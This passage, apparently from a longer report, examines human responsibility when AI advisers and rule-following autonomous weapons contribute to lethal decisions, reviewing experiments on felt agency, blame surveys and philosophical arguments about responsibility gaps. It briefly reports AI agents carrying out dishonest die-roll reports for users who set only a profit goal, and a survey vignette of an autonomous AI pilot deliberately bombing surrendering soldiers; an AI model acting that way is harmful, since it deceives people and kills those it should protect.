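Researchers can ask participants to rate how responsible they feel after a decision, for example on a scale from "not at all responsible" to "fully responsible". But people may give the answer they think they ought to give. A cadet training to command others, for instance, might be reluctant to admit feeling less than fully responsible.

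The other measure is intentional binding. When people cause something on purpose, they tend to judge the interval between their action and its effect as shorter than it was. In an experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone half a second later and estimates the gap. If the estimates averaged 350 milliseconds when participants chose which key to press and 450 when a computer chose for them, researchers would conclude that participants had a stronger "sense of agency", the feeling of causing something, when they chose for themselves. Few participants will guess what the estimates are used to measure, so they have little reason to distort them.

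Psychologists disagree about what binding measures, though. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, cite experiments in which people also perceived a shorter interval after movements they had not intended, and between two events that nobody caused. Binding may therefore depend more on seeing a causal link than on intending the result. Le and colleagues treat binding as a sign of a background sense of having caused something, and self-ratings as a considered judgement about who was in control. A drone operator could easily have a vivid sense that pressing the button caused the explosion and still judge that the software was responsible for choosing the target.

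### Advice and felt responsibility

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had cadets play drone operators in three rounds, one without AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. Some trials were morally hard because attacking the enemy risked collateral damage. The AIs influenced the cadets' decisions in those trials, and the cadets said they felt less responsible with either AI than without one.

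The conservative AI is more like a weapon with restraint than the aggressive AI is. It apparently lowered the ratings too, so the effect can't be fully explained by cadets denying responsibility for attacks that the aggressive AI had persuaded them to make. However, the conservative AI still leaves the final decision to the cadet, whereas a weapon that refuses to fire does not.

Binding was stronger in the morally hard trials than in the others. This comparison is between kinds of trial, so it doesn't show that working with an AI strengthened the cadets' sense of agency. The result also may not be stable, since the same group's earlier radar-screen experiment found weaker binding in hard trials and no significant change in binding as the machine gave more help.

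The group's other 2025 experiment, reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, added time pressure. Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Belgian academy to decide whether to attack groups of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some trials and clearly wrong in others. In the hard trials, attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding back could mean losing allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds for each decision in one half of the experiment and 4 seconds in the other. They worked both with and without an AI, which made its recommendation after they had looked at the situation. After each decision, they saw a picture of the outcome and then rated their responsibility from −100 to 100.

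The ratings averaged 69.11 with the AI and 75.22 without it. That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small, at about 3 per cent of the scale's length, or roughly 85 versus 88 on a scale from 0 to 100. The drop was fairly consistent, however. The published test statistic suggests that about seven in ten participants gave lower ratings with the AI, assuming that the differences between people follow a bell curve.

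Time pressure also lowered responsibility ratings, from 73.26 with 15 seconds to 70.82 with 4. Salatino and colleagues think this supports their prediction that people in a hurry would rely more on the AI, but the averages combine decisions made with and without it. People may feel less responsible for any choice they had little time to think about, whether or not a machine advised them. Testing the prediction would require comparing how often participants followed bad advice with 4 seconds and with 15, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

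The paper also does not report that the AI changed how often people attacked. The only effect it reports is that of trial type. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of trials where an attack was clearly justified, 60 per cent of the hard ones and 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong. The paper therefore provides no evidence that people attacked more because they felt less responsible. But as in the radar-screen experiment, a single attack rate could hide the AI's influence if the AI advised firing in some trials and holding fire in others.

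Feeling six points less responsible harms nobody if the operator's behaviour stays the same. It would matter if operators who felt less responsible also checked less, because they would then authorise more wrongful attacks. Neither of the two experiments that report attack rates shows this, and a person who rates their responsibility at the equivalent of 85 out of 100 still feels largely responsible.

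The drop in felt responsibility could be larger in other settings. In the radar-screen experiment, ratings fell by about 25 points from the least help to the most, perhaps partly because cadets gave one rating for a whole block of decisions instead of rating each decision after seeing its outcome. An operator who has spent months with a machine that is nearly always right might also feel less responsible than someone who first used it an hour ago, but experiments this short can't test that.

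Results from cadets may also not carry over to other people. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets felt less agency than civilians when they disobeyed an order, even when they did so to help someone. If the same is true when people reject a machine's recommendation, a trained operator who overrules a weapon might feel detached from that decision, even though it was entirely their own.

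### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former U.S. Navy pilot, argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the consequences of what they do with it. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) cites a 2006 paper of hers for the claim that as people depend more on computers for their decisions, they can come to feel less responsible for the results.

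A buffer could work by distancing the operator from the target, who appears as a white square and never a face, or by making the computer seem to have taken part in the decision. The Belgian experiments help to separate these explanations, since participants looked at a screen whether or not the AI advised them. Distance was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain why the AI lowered their ratings.

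Even a partner run by a simple program can make people feel that they are sharing control. Le and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 123 and 102 people in the final analyses, in which a circle grew on the screen until somebody stopped it. Participants lost fewer points the longer they waited, but they lost the most if the circle turned red. They played some rounds alone and others with Bobby, a smiling face controlled by the program, which could also stop the circle. Bobby did so on up to 30 per cent of trials, and only when the circle was already large.

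Participants felt less in control when Bobby could step in, even on the trials where they stopped the circle themselves. On a scale from 1 to 100, their ratings fell from 69 to 63 in the first experiment and from 72 to 62 in the second. When Bobby could only watch, the ratings did not fall significantly. Binding, by contrast, was slightly stronger when Bobby could step in, although the evidence was weak.

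This experiment is the closest of these to a weapon's restraint, because the partner might prevent the worst outcome if the participant failed to. It suggests that an operator could feel less in control because the weapon might intervene, even when it doesn't. But participants rated their control over a coloured circle rather than responsibility for a death. The partner also acted in their place, whereas a weapon with restraint cancels something the operator has already decided to do.

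### How much choice people need

Sharing a decision with a machine doesn't always reduce felt responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flight videos of problems such as bad weather or a broken camera, and had up to seven seconds to choose the drone's response. The screen always listed six actions. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action.

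People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The researchers found no significant difference among the groups with two or more. So the AI could cut the options from six to two without measurably reducing how responsible people felt.

In the final video, every action led to a crash, even the plausible ones, so no participant could have prevented it. Yet those who had picked from several options felt more responsible than those who had been given only one. The questionnaire came only at the end, so they may have been thinking of earlier crashes that their own mistakes had caused. If they were thinking of the last crash, however, their feeling of responsibility depended on the appearance of a choice. A designer could exploit this by adding options that make no difference, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

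The results suggest that an operator's sense of responsibility depends on the stage at which a weapon applies its rules. Operators might still feel responsible if the software removes protected targets beforehand and lets them choose among several lawful attacks, but might not if it presents a single target to approve or reject. Participants with one available action were in a similar position to operators shown a single target, and they rejected the action in only 22 of roughly 700 decisions. However, rejecting it couldn't save the drone, whereas an operator watching a flatbed truck may be right to reject the attack.

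Only the group with a single option made significantly better decisions than the others, and that group also felt less responsible. A military that cared only about accuracy might accept this weaker sense of responsibility, but it would then have little reason to keep the operator involved.

### Giving orders to a machine

Commanders have always acted through other people, so the fair comparison for a robot is often a human subordinate. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) paid participants small sums for ordering real, mildly painful electric shocks to another person. Participants were sometimes free to decide and sometimes only passed on the experimenter's order. Either a human or a simple machine pressed the button.

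In the first of two studies, brain regions associated with empathy were less active in people who ordered or relayed a shock than in people from an earlier experiment who had delivered one themselves. In the second, the researchers measured binding and found no difference in the sense of agency between deciding and relaying, whether a human or a machine carried out the order. One electrical brain response connected with the victim's pain was larger when a machine carried it out.

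This suggests that the chain of command itself makes commanders feel detached from the attacks they order, and that replacing the last soldier in the chain with a robot need not make them feel more detached. Commanders who feel detached from an autonomous weapon's attacks might have felt just as detached from an infantry company's. The evidence is limited, partly because the first study had usable brain scans from only 23 people. The machine also always carried out its orders. A soldier might refuse an order to hurt someone, and a weapon with built-in restraints might not carry it out. Either possibility could change how the person giving the order feels.

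### Handing over the dirty work

Some people may want the buffer. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and elsewhere ran 13 experiments with over 8,000 people for a 2025 paper in *Nature*, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*. Neuroscience News explains that psychologists often study dishonesty with a die-roll task, in which participants see a die roll, report the number, and earn more money for reporting higher numbers. Some participants could have an AI report for them.

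People cheated more when they delegated to an AI. Scientific American reports that they were especially likely to cheat when they could give the AI a goal, such as making money, and let it work out how to reach it, without explicitly asking it to cheat. Someone who types "maximise profit" can tell themselves that they never asked the AI to lie.

A commander who sets a weapon's goals could take the same comfort in a vague order. "Destroy enemy transport in this district, within the rules" leaves the weapon to determine which trucks count as enemy transport. If it strikes a farmer, the commander never ordered an attack on a farmer. Unlike the cheats, who made money from cheating, most commanders gain nothing from killing a farmer and would much rather avoid it, though they might gain from not having to look closely at each truck.

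*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment on sharing money with another person. Participants who involved an AI in the decision gave significantly less. Those who considered the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it, although they might have been justifying a choice they already wanted to make. Surprisingly, generous people were more likely to involve the AI than selfish ones. The paper's explanation is that breaking a norm bothers generous people more, so they gain more from sharing the burden. If so, a conscientious operator might be more drawn than a callous one to a weapon that follows targeting rules, because the callous operator wouldn't feel guilty anyway.

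Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) call machines "moral proxies" when people can use them to carry out or disguise questionable behaviour. A weapon that follows targeting rules should be a worse proxy for deliberate wrongdoing, because it would not carry out the attacks a wrongdoer wanted. The danger is that an operator with honest doubts about an attack will leave the machine to settle them.

### Whom observers blame

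How people blame others is easier to study, since researchers can describe the same killing to everyone and change only who or what was in control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) did this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story they read, a general named Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. About half the participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

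Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, by 0.6 standard deviations in the United States, 0.8 in Japan and 1.2 in Germany. The AI's overall average rating was still above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Kneer and Christen had asked separately about causal responsibility, so participants probably didn't just mean that the AI had caused the deaths. They may have imagined that it had malicious intentions, or they may have used the language of blame as shorthand.

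Participants held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent a human pilot, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, although he did the same thing in both versions. Averaged across the general and the pilot, responsibility did not differ significantly between the versions. But in the AI version, participants assigned some of the responsibility to a machine. The general was the only human to blame, and they held him less responsible than participants held the human pilot in the other version.

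For *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025), Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of the American public, varying how much of the work a human or a machine did. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone operator less if the machine had more autonomy. Autonomy barely changed how reliable people thought the system was, but it reduced what the researchers call interpersonal trust. The public apparently thinks a machine can be as reliable as a person without being trustworthy in the way a person is. This resembles the earlier distinction between performance trust and moral trust.

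Verdiesen and colleagues got opposite results from two groups. They described a drone that protected a supply convoy near Mosul by attacking an approaching car. The attack killed four people who appeared to be armed and five children playing near the road. In one version, a human operated the drone. In the other two it was autonomous, and one of these described it weighing up its options. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with several statements, including "The drone is to blame for the action."

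Among 239 military and civilian staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, average agreement was 23 for the human-operated drone and 15 and 18 for the two autonomous drones. Among 294 civilians recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, average agreement was 29 for the human-operated drone and about 50 for both autonomous drones.

| | Whom or what people judged | When the machine had more autonomy |
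|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Christen | The pilot, human or AI | Less responsible |
| Kneer and Christen | The commander | More responsible |
| Zwald and colleagues | The drone operator | Less blame |
| Verdiesen and colleagues, Dutch defence staff | The drone | Less blame |
| Verdiesen and colleagues, online civilians | The drone | More blame |

The findings about humans may not conflict. As a weapon becomes more autonomous, its operator has less to do with the particular attack, so people have a reason to blame the operator less. The general's role stays the same, but he no longer has a human subordinate who can take most of the blame. After the same strike, the public could therefore blame the operator less and the commander more. However, Kneer and Christen also cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task escaped more punishment if they delegated it to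 a machine rather than a human. Kneer and Christen are inconsistent on this point. They write at one point that people partly excuse superiors who work with machines, but their ratings show that the general fared worse.

The Dutch disagreement is harder to interpret because the statement "the drone is to blame" is ambiguous. When a human operates the drone, someone who agrees might mean the aircraft or the people flying it. If the defence staff took it to include the crew, they were blaming humans more than machines, as Kneer and Christen's participants did. The civilians may have taken it literally, which could explain why they blamed the drone more when it decided for itself. The defence staff also gave low ratings in every version, so on the whole they rejected the idea of blaming a drone. The two groups differed in nationality and recruitment as well as occupation, and Verdiesen and colleagues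 say the studies can't be compared directly.

These surveys provide little evidence about weapons designed to show restraint. EMEX2 deliberately commits a war crime, the opposite of what a weapon with targeting rules should do, and in the Mosul story nobody had reason to expect the drone to hold back for the children. Observers might blame an operator less if the operator chose a weapon with a safeguard, because that choice looks careful. They might equally blame the operator more if they learned that the operator had doubts and fired anyway.

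### Blamed and blameworthy

Blaming an operator less can be fair. An operator who could not have foreseen or stopped an attack deserves less blame for it than one who picked the target, and Zwald's respondents may have blamed operators less for that reason. Reducing blame is unfair if the operator had time to look at the truck but did not.

Observers can also blame the wrong party. Philosophers broadly agree that today's machines are not appropriate targets of moral blame, but Kneer and Christen's participants blamed one anyway. *Intelligence brings responsibility*, a study of imaginary driving incidents, also found that people held an AI assistant responsible alongside the human driver. The philosopher John Danaher has pointed out that manufacturers and users could exploit this by steering blame towards the machine. For example, a ministry could truthfully announce that "the system failed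 to recognise the vehicle" and still draw attention away from whoever decided which vehicles the system should recognise.

The opposite mistake is to make the operator a scapegoat. *Who is controlling whom*, a paper on human control of AI in security, warns that people who make the final decision may be held responsible for the AI's mistakes. An operator who has four seconds to decide and one recommended action is the person closest to the death and the easiest to blame. The operator may accept that blame, since people sometimes feel responsible for outcomes they couldn't have changed.

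The operator who approved the attack on the flatbed truck might feel little responsibility, because the drone's last check did not stop the attack. The farmer's family might blame the operator, the general or the drone. An investigator could not tell from either reaction whether the operator had good reason to think the last check covered farm trucks, or whether anyone had told the operator that approving the attack would count as identifying the target.

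## Who is morally responsible when a rule-following weapon kills a civilian?

Whether the operator who approved the attack on the flatbed truck deserves blame depends on what they controlled and could have known. The same is true of everyone else who contributed to the attack. Some philosophers argue that an autonomous weapon can kill a civilian wrongfully without anyone being to blame, because nobody controls or knows enough about what it will do. They call this a responsibility gap.

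People decide where to send a weapon with fixed targeting rules, how to test it and how much error to accept, which weakens the argument that nobody is responsible when it kills a civilian. But some deaths will still be nobody's fault, and trust in the weapon can make them hard to distinguish from deaths caused by carelessness.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines, whose operators can learn from the manual what the machine will do. This knowledge gives them control over the machine and makes them responsible for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

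A machine that keeps learning while people use it disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. No operator did anything wrong either.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the idea to war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender, much as in the story Kneer and Christen later gave their survey participants. The weapon acts for its own reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow asks who should be tried for the war crime, and rejects the programmer, the commander and the machine.

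Combined, their argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a killing only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. When a weapon is autonomous enough, no person has enough control or foresight over whom it kills.
3. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
4. So for some wrongful killings, there is nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible.
5. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.
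6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias stops at the fourth step. He thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so morality and law will have to find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow goes on to the ban, arguing that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, contrasts this argument with worries about proliferation or abuse by states. Those worries depend on circumstances, whereas the gap is supposed to make the weapons wrong in principle.

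### Can the weapon be responsible?

The claim that the weapon cannot be responsible is the easiest to accept. Sparrow argues that an agent can be responsible only if it can be punished, and can be punished only if it can suffer. On his view, docking a robot's wages or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

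People blame generals who died long ago, so responsibility may not depend so closely on punishment. In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) argues without appealing to punishment that present machines aren't moral agents, because they can't reflect on what they are doing, evaluate their reasons and act on that evaluation. A weapon can check whether a target is near a cultural landmark, but it can't evaluate whether the rule is a good one.

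### Commanders and the risks they run

The claim that no person has enough control is much more doubtful. A drunk driver who kills someone didn't choose the victim and couldn't predict who it would be, but is responsible for the death because they chose to run the risk. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a town controls where it goes, for how long and under which rules, even if they can't control which truck it attacks.

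Sparrow accepts that the commander is responsible for what existing weapons do. He compares them to long-range artillery, where the officer who ordered the fire is responsible even if a shell lands off target. He thinks the comparison fails once weapons really choose their own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what the weapon does but don't determine it. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for any adult to control fully but too immature to blame.

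Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. When child soldiers in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group active in northern Uganda and nearby countries, killed civilians, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the other adults who armed and led the children were responsible. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, like letting a learner drive alone.

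Simpson and Müller agree that responsibility gaps like the one Sparrow describes can exist. For example, in 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, and if their parents couldn't have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible. That case differs from a killing by an autonomous weapon because nobody had armed the boys and sent them out to kill.

This reply shows who is responsible when deploying the weapon was negligent, but not that anyone is to blame when a commander had good reason to think a well-tested weapon was competent and it killed a civilian anyway.

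Unlike Sparrow's robot, which has its own reasons for killing prisoners, a weapon that follows targeting rules has fixed rules that people can read. But the software that recognises targets may be a neural network, and Matthias points out that nobody can inspect one to see what it has or hasn't learned. Programmers may know that the weapon has a rule against attacking ambulances without knowing which ambulances it will recognise. The commander can then foresee that it will sometimes attack a civilian, but not which one.

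Matthias thinks this kind of foresight doesn't help assign responsibility. Even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, he says, that is no guarantee against errors. He is right that nobody can tell from the figure who caused a particular failure. But it can help people decide whether to use the lift at all, and it is fair to hold them responsible for that decision.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler holds commanders to a stricter standard, taken from the U.S. Navy. A captain loses her command if her ship has a negligent collision, even if she was asleep in her cabin at the time. Filler explains that the Navy removes leaders who fail to build crews that can act responsibly without them, rather than punishing leaders for every failure. This may be a good policy because it gives captains a strong reason to train their crews, but it doesn't show that every captain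 who loses her command deserves moral blame.

### Designers and states

Designers also control more than the argument suggests. Matthias describes software for diagnosing lung cancer whose programmers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, because missing a cancer is worse. They can't prevent every false alarm, but they chose the balance between the two errors. The designers of a weapon similarly decide how many missed launchers to accept in order to spare one farmer.

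Sparrow would excuse designers who clearly warned buyers about a weapon's limits, because the people who deploy it anyway take on the responsibility. That seems right when the designers couldn't have avoided the limit. But a warning wouldn't excuse programmers who let an operator's approval count as identification of the target if they could have fixed this in an afternoon.

Designers, commanders and operators do not share a fixed amount of blame. If the programmers were careless, that may not reduce the blame of an operator who approved the attack despite doubts.

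Responsibility is harder to assign when a death results from several reasonable decisions. Suppose the programmers assumed that operators would approve only clearly hostile targets, while the instructors assumed that the drone would catch unclear ones. Each assumption was sensible given what that team had been told, but nobody had the job of comparing them. Here it may make more sense to blame the institution. Erskine argues that organisations such as states can be moral agents because they can deliberate and act on reasons. A defence ministry can also compensate the family and change the software, which no single programmer could do.

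But the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, held that people, not abstract entities, commit international crimes, and that enforcing the law means punishing them. A ministry that readily accepts blame may also be protecting an official who should have assigned someone to compare the assumptions.

### Setting a tolerable error rate

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault, and try to work out when that is permissible. They start with the example of a bridge, which engineers must build to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have given the cost of building it and the danger if it fails. If the bridge collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the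 builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But no one is responsible if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years and making it strong enough would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

A weapon's tolerance level would specify how reliably it must attack only combatants. The government would set and enforce this level, engineers would build the weapon to meet it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions the level covers. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the deaths that resulted.

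Suppose everyone does their part and the weapon kills one civilian for every hundred combatants, which the standard allows. Simpson and Müller would say nobody is to blame, though someone may still owe compensation. They compare this to a company that sells a valuable malaria drug knowing it will make a few patients hallucinate.

They set two conditions for such a standard. The weapon must put civilians on the enemy's side at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows.

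Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show that reducing the total number of deaths isn't enough. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the other million, leaving 11 deaths. The second policy saves more lives, but it does so by putting a million people in greater danger. They think a good enough weapon would avoid this problem because it would make both civilians and soldiers safer.

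However, they treat civilians as a single group. A weapon that is good at recognising ambulances but bad at recognising loads of pipe could make most of a town safer and its farmers less safe, like the policy that saves more lives by endangering a minority.

Regulators also have to account for operators' trust in a weapon. In the earlier invented example, that trust led to more wrongful strikes than a weapon without restraint would have made. If regulators tested the weapon with operators who had not yet learned to trust it, they would miss this effect and approve the weapon. The tolerance level therefore has to apply to the weapon as used by operators who trust it. Regulators who knew about this effect and ignored it would share the blame for the extra deaths.

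The civilians at risk also have no say in the standard. A government answers to its own voters, who would like to keep their soldiers out of danger. Sparrow could object that it is disrespectful to tell a farmer's family that his death was within tolerance. Simpson and Müller reply that people no longer find artillery disrespectful and will probably get used to robots too. They may be right, but getting used to a practice doesn't make it respectful.

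### Accepting responsibility beforehand

Another way to close the gap is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. In what its proponents call a "moral gambit", the people who design, deploy or use an autonomous weapon know that it may do something nobody intended, hope that it won't, and agree in advance to take responsibility if it does. They have to agree freely and with good information, so the responsibility can't simply come with the job. Other philosophers have proposed a "blank check", in which someone accepts such responsibility in return for the prestige of high office.

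The gambit's proponents accept it only for weapons that people use without intending to kill, because otherwise the gamble is with other people's lives. They therefore don't think it justifies lethal autonomous weapons. Critics could reply that this reasoning would rule out too much, since an officer who orders artillery fire near a village also gambles with other people's lives.

Agreeing in advance to take the blame for a death doesn't make someone blameworthy, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence hasn't committed his crime. Such an agreement can settle who explains the death, pays compensation or resigns, and it might make people more careful. But it can't show that a person who took every reasonable precaution deserves blame. Junior operators may also find it hard to refuse such an agreement.

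### Four kinds of gap

Philosophers have distinguished four kinds of responsibility gap, and finding someone to blame would not close all of them.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the truck attack |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability gap | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | Everyone involved took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability gap | People who understand their own part well enough to explain it to others | The operator can't tell the farmer's family why the drone attacked |
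| Public accountability gap | Officials who can explain the decision to the public | The defence ministry can't explain how the software works, or won't |
| Active responsibility gap | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | The operator leaves the check to the drone, and the programmers leave it to the operator |

Matthias was writing mainly about culpability, and solving that problem may not solve the others. A tolerance level might show that nobody was to blame for the farmer's death, but his family might still have no explanation. A general who resigns may not be able to give them one either.

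Trust in a weapon's restraint contributes most directly to the active responsibility gap. That gap exists before anyone has died, so closing it could prevent a death. People can still be blamed when the gap exists, because two people who each left a duty to the other may both be at fault.

### When is trust an excuse?

An operator's belief that the weapon would hold its fire is an excuse only if the belief was reasonable and, if true, would have made the attack acceptable.

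A military's certification of a weapon, meaning its official approval after testing, is good evidence only for conditions like those in the tests. Filler gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities that flags certain behaviour as hostile, when people in the countryside do the same things for innocent reasons. If someone uses it in the countryside, he says, the failure belongs to the person who relied on its certification without considering the context, not to the machine.

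Filler also says that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is like ordering fire on an unverified report. The comparison fits a decision-support system better than it fits a weapon's own check before it strikes. An officer can try to verify a report before acting on it, but the drone runs its last check after the operator has approved the attack. The operator therefore has to ask earlier, in training or in the briefing, whether that check covers farm trucks.

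In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks who is responsible for such harms. The answer depends partly on why the person didn't foresee the harm. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings may sincerely not know that it will hurt the patient, but she is to blame for not knowing, because she should have read the warnings and easily could have.

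How much an operator should find out about a weapon depends on the danger and on what they can realistically do. An operator with forty seconds to decide can't examine the software. They may have had weeks beforehand to ask about it, but a junior operator might reasonably assume that the commander had already asked.

Philosophers disagree about how far the blame extends. Suppose two operators skip the same briefing, and one of them later kills a farmer because of something they missed. Some philosophers would blame both equally, because they made the same choice and only luck made the outcomes differ. Others would also blame the operator who killed the farmer for the death. On either view, ignorance doesn't fully excuse that operator.

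### Three operators

Suppose three operators use the same certified drone, and each approves an attack that kills a farmer. In tests, the drone failed to block 2 per cent of unlawful attacks.

The operator in the first case had heard that the drone has "a 2 per cent error rate". If she wrongly approves five attacks in every hundred, and the drone does as well as it did in the tests, that rate means one wrongful strike in every thousand approvals. But the same words could describe a sensor that mistakes 2 per cent of civilians for fighters. In the crowd described earlier, about half of the people such a weapon attacked were not lawful targets. If nobody explained the figure, much of the fault for misplaced trust lies with whoever wrote the briefing.

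If she did understand it, she knew that the drone might fail and can't plead ignorance. She has to argue that the risk was worth taking. That is a good defence if she checked the truck as well as she could, had strong evidence that it carried rockets and was trying to protect people nearby. It is a bad one if she thought the truck was probably civilian and counted on the drone to block the attack. The 2 per cent figure is an average over the test cases, but she had evidence about this particular truck.

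Her commander can't claim ignorance of the risk either, because if operators across the force approve a thousand attacks with this error rate, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 63 per cent.

In the second case, the operator asked how often the drone fails and his superiors refused to tell him, perhaps because an enemy could exploit the figure. He knows that he lacks this information, so he should approve only attacks that he would have approved with an ordinary missile. He has a good excuse if he does this and makes a reasonable mistake, but a weaker one if he approves a doubtful attack because the drone is certified.

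The operator's superiors are responsible for leaving him to guess what to expect from the drone. On Matthias's account, operators take on responsibility because the manual tells them what to expect. Superiors who withhold that information can't expect the responsibility to pass to the operator in full. If they had falsely told him that the drone never fails, they would bear much more of the blame.

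The operator in the third case had seen the drone attack two wrong targets. After several weeks without another mistake, she stopped checking. Her ignorance about the truck is the hardest to excuse, because she had evidence against trusting the drone and gave up her best chance of catching its next mistake. The certificate does little to excuse her, since the errors she saw happened after the tests and in the conditions where she works.

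The operator would have a better excuse if she had reported the weapon's errors and engineers had told her they had fixed them. Her commander would share the blame if the unit gave her only four seconds for each target, or left her for months to supervise a machine that almost never required her to intervene. As Hawley argued about the Patriot, people are bad at supervising machines that rarely require intervention.

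It also matters whether checking would have helped. If the pipes would have looked like launch rails however long she watched, her failure to check didn't cause the farmer's death. She was still careless, and might have deserved the same criticism even if the truck had carried rockets.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on teams of people and drones, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation makes clear who is accountable for what.

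Blame can fall on the operator without anyone planning it. The operator was the last person who could have stopped the attack, and the drone's log records the exact second they approved it. Investigators might have to trace a meeting held years earlier at another organisation to find out who decided that this approval would count as identifying the target.

The Patriot that shot down the F-18 shows how a real mistake can distract from a larger failure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who gave the wrong order, but commanders had set up the batteries so that this order was enough to make one fire. Filler notes that senior leaders can claim they lacked the knowledge or control that would make them accountable, which pushes accountability onto the people below them.

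One way to judge whether an operator deserves blame is to ask what other competent operators would have done with the same training, information and time. If most would have approved the attack on the truck, it would be unfair to put all the blame on this operator. But she deserves some blame if most would have held fire because of the doubtful tubes, even if the software was also badly designed. The operator who saw errors and stopped checking can't escape blame by claiming that she is being blamed for the system's failures.

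### Command responsibility in law

Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be criminally responsible for crimes that subordinates commit. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinates, must have known or had reason to know about the crimes, and must have failed to prevent or punish them. A commander who ignored warnings can therefore be responsible even without having known about the crimes.

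The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't apply neatly to autonomous weapons. A drone can't commit a crime, and a commander can't punish it. If an operator uses the drone to commit a war crime, the doctrine covers the operator's superiors as usual. If the drone kills a civilian because of a software error, there may be no crime by a subordinate for the commander to answer for.

A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander or operator had committed a crime directly. War crimes generally require intent, and courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough. A commander who carelessly trusted a certified drone might therefore deserve moral blame without being guilty of a war crime. The state may owe compensation if the attack broke the law of war, even if no court convicts anyone.

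## May a person leave the moral judgement to an algorithm?

An operator who trusted a well-tested weapon may have a good excuse when it kills a farmer, but that doesn't settle whether the operator should have let the weapon decide. Some philosophers think a person must judge for themselves whether to kill someone, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Others think that anyone who insists on their own judgement when a machine would do better is putting strangers' lives at needless risk. Letting a weapon apply a rule that people have thought through is far easier to defend than letting it decide what matters morally.

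### What a person can hand over

Suppose the enemy parks a rocket launcher near a village clinic.

A commander can make the moral judgement herself by adopting a rule in advance, then let the weapon apply it. For example, she decides that no launcher is worth an attack within 200 metres of a clinic, and the weapon measures the distance.

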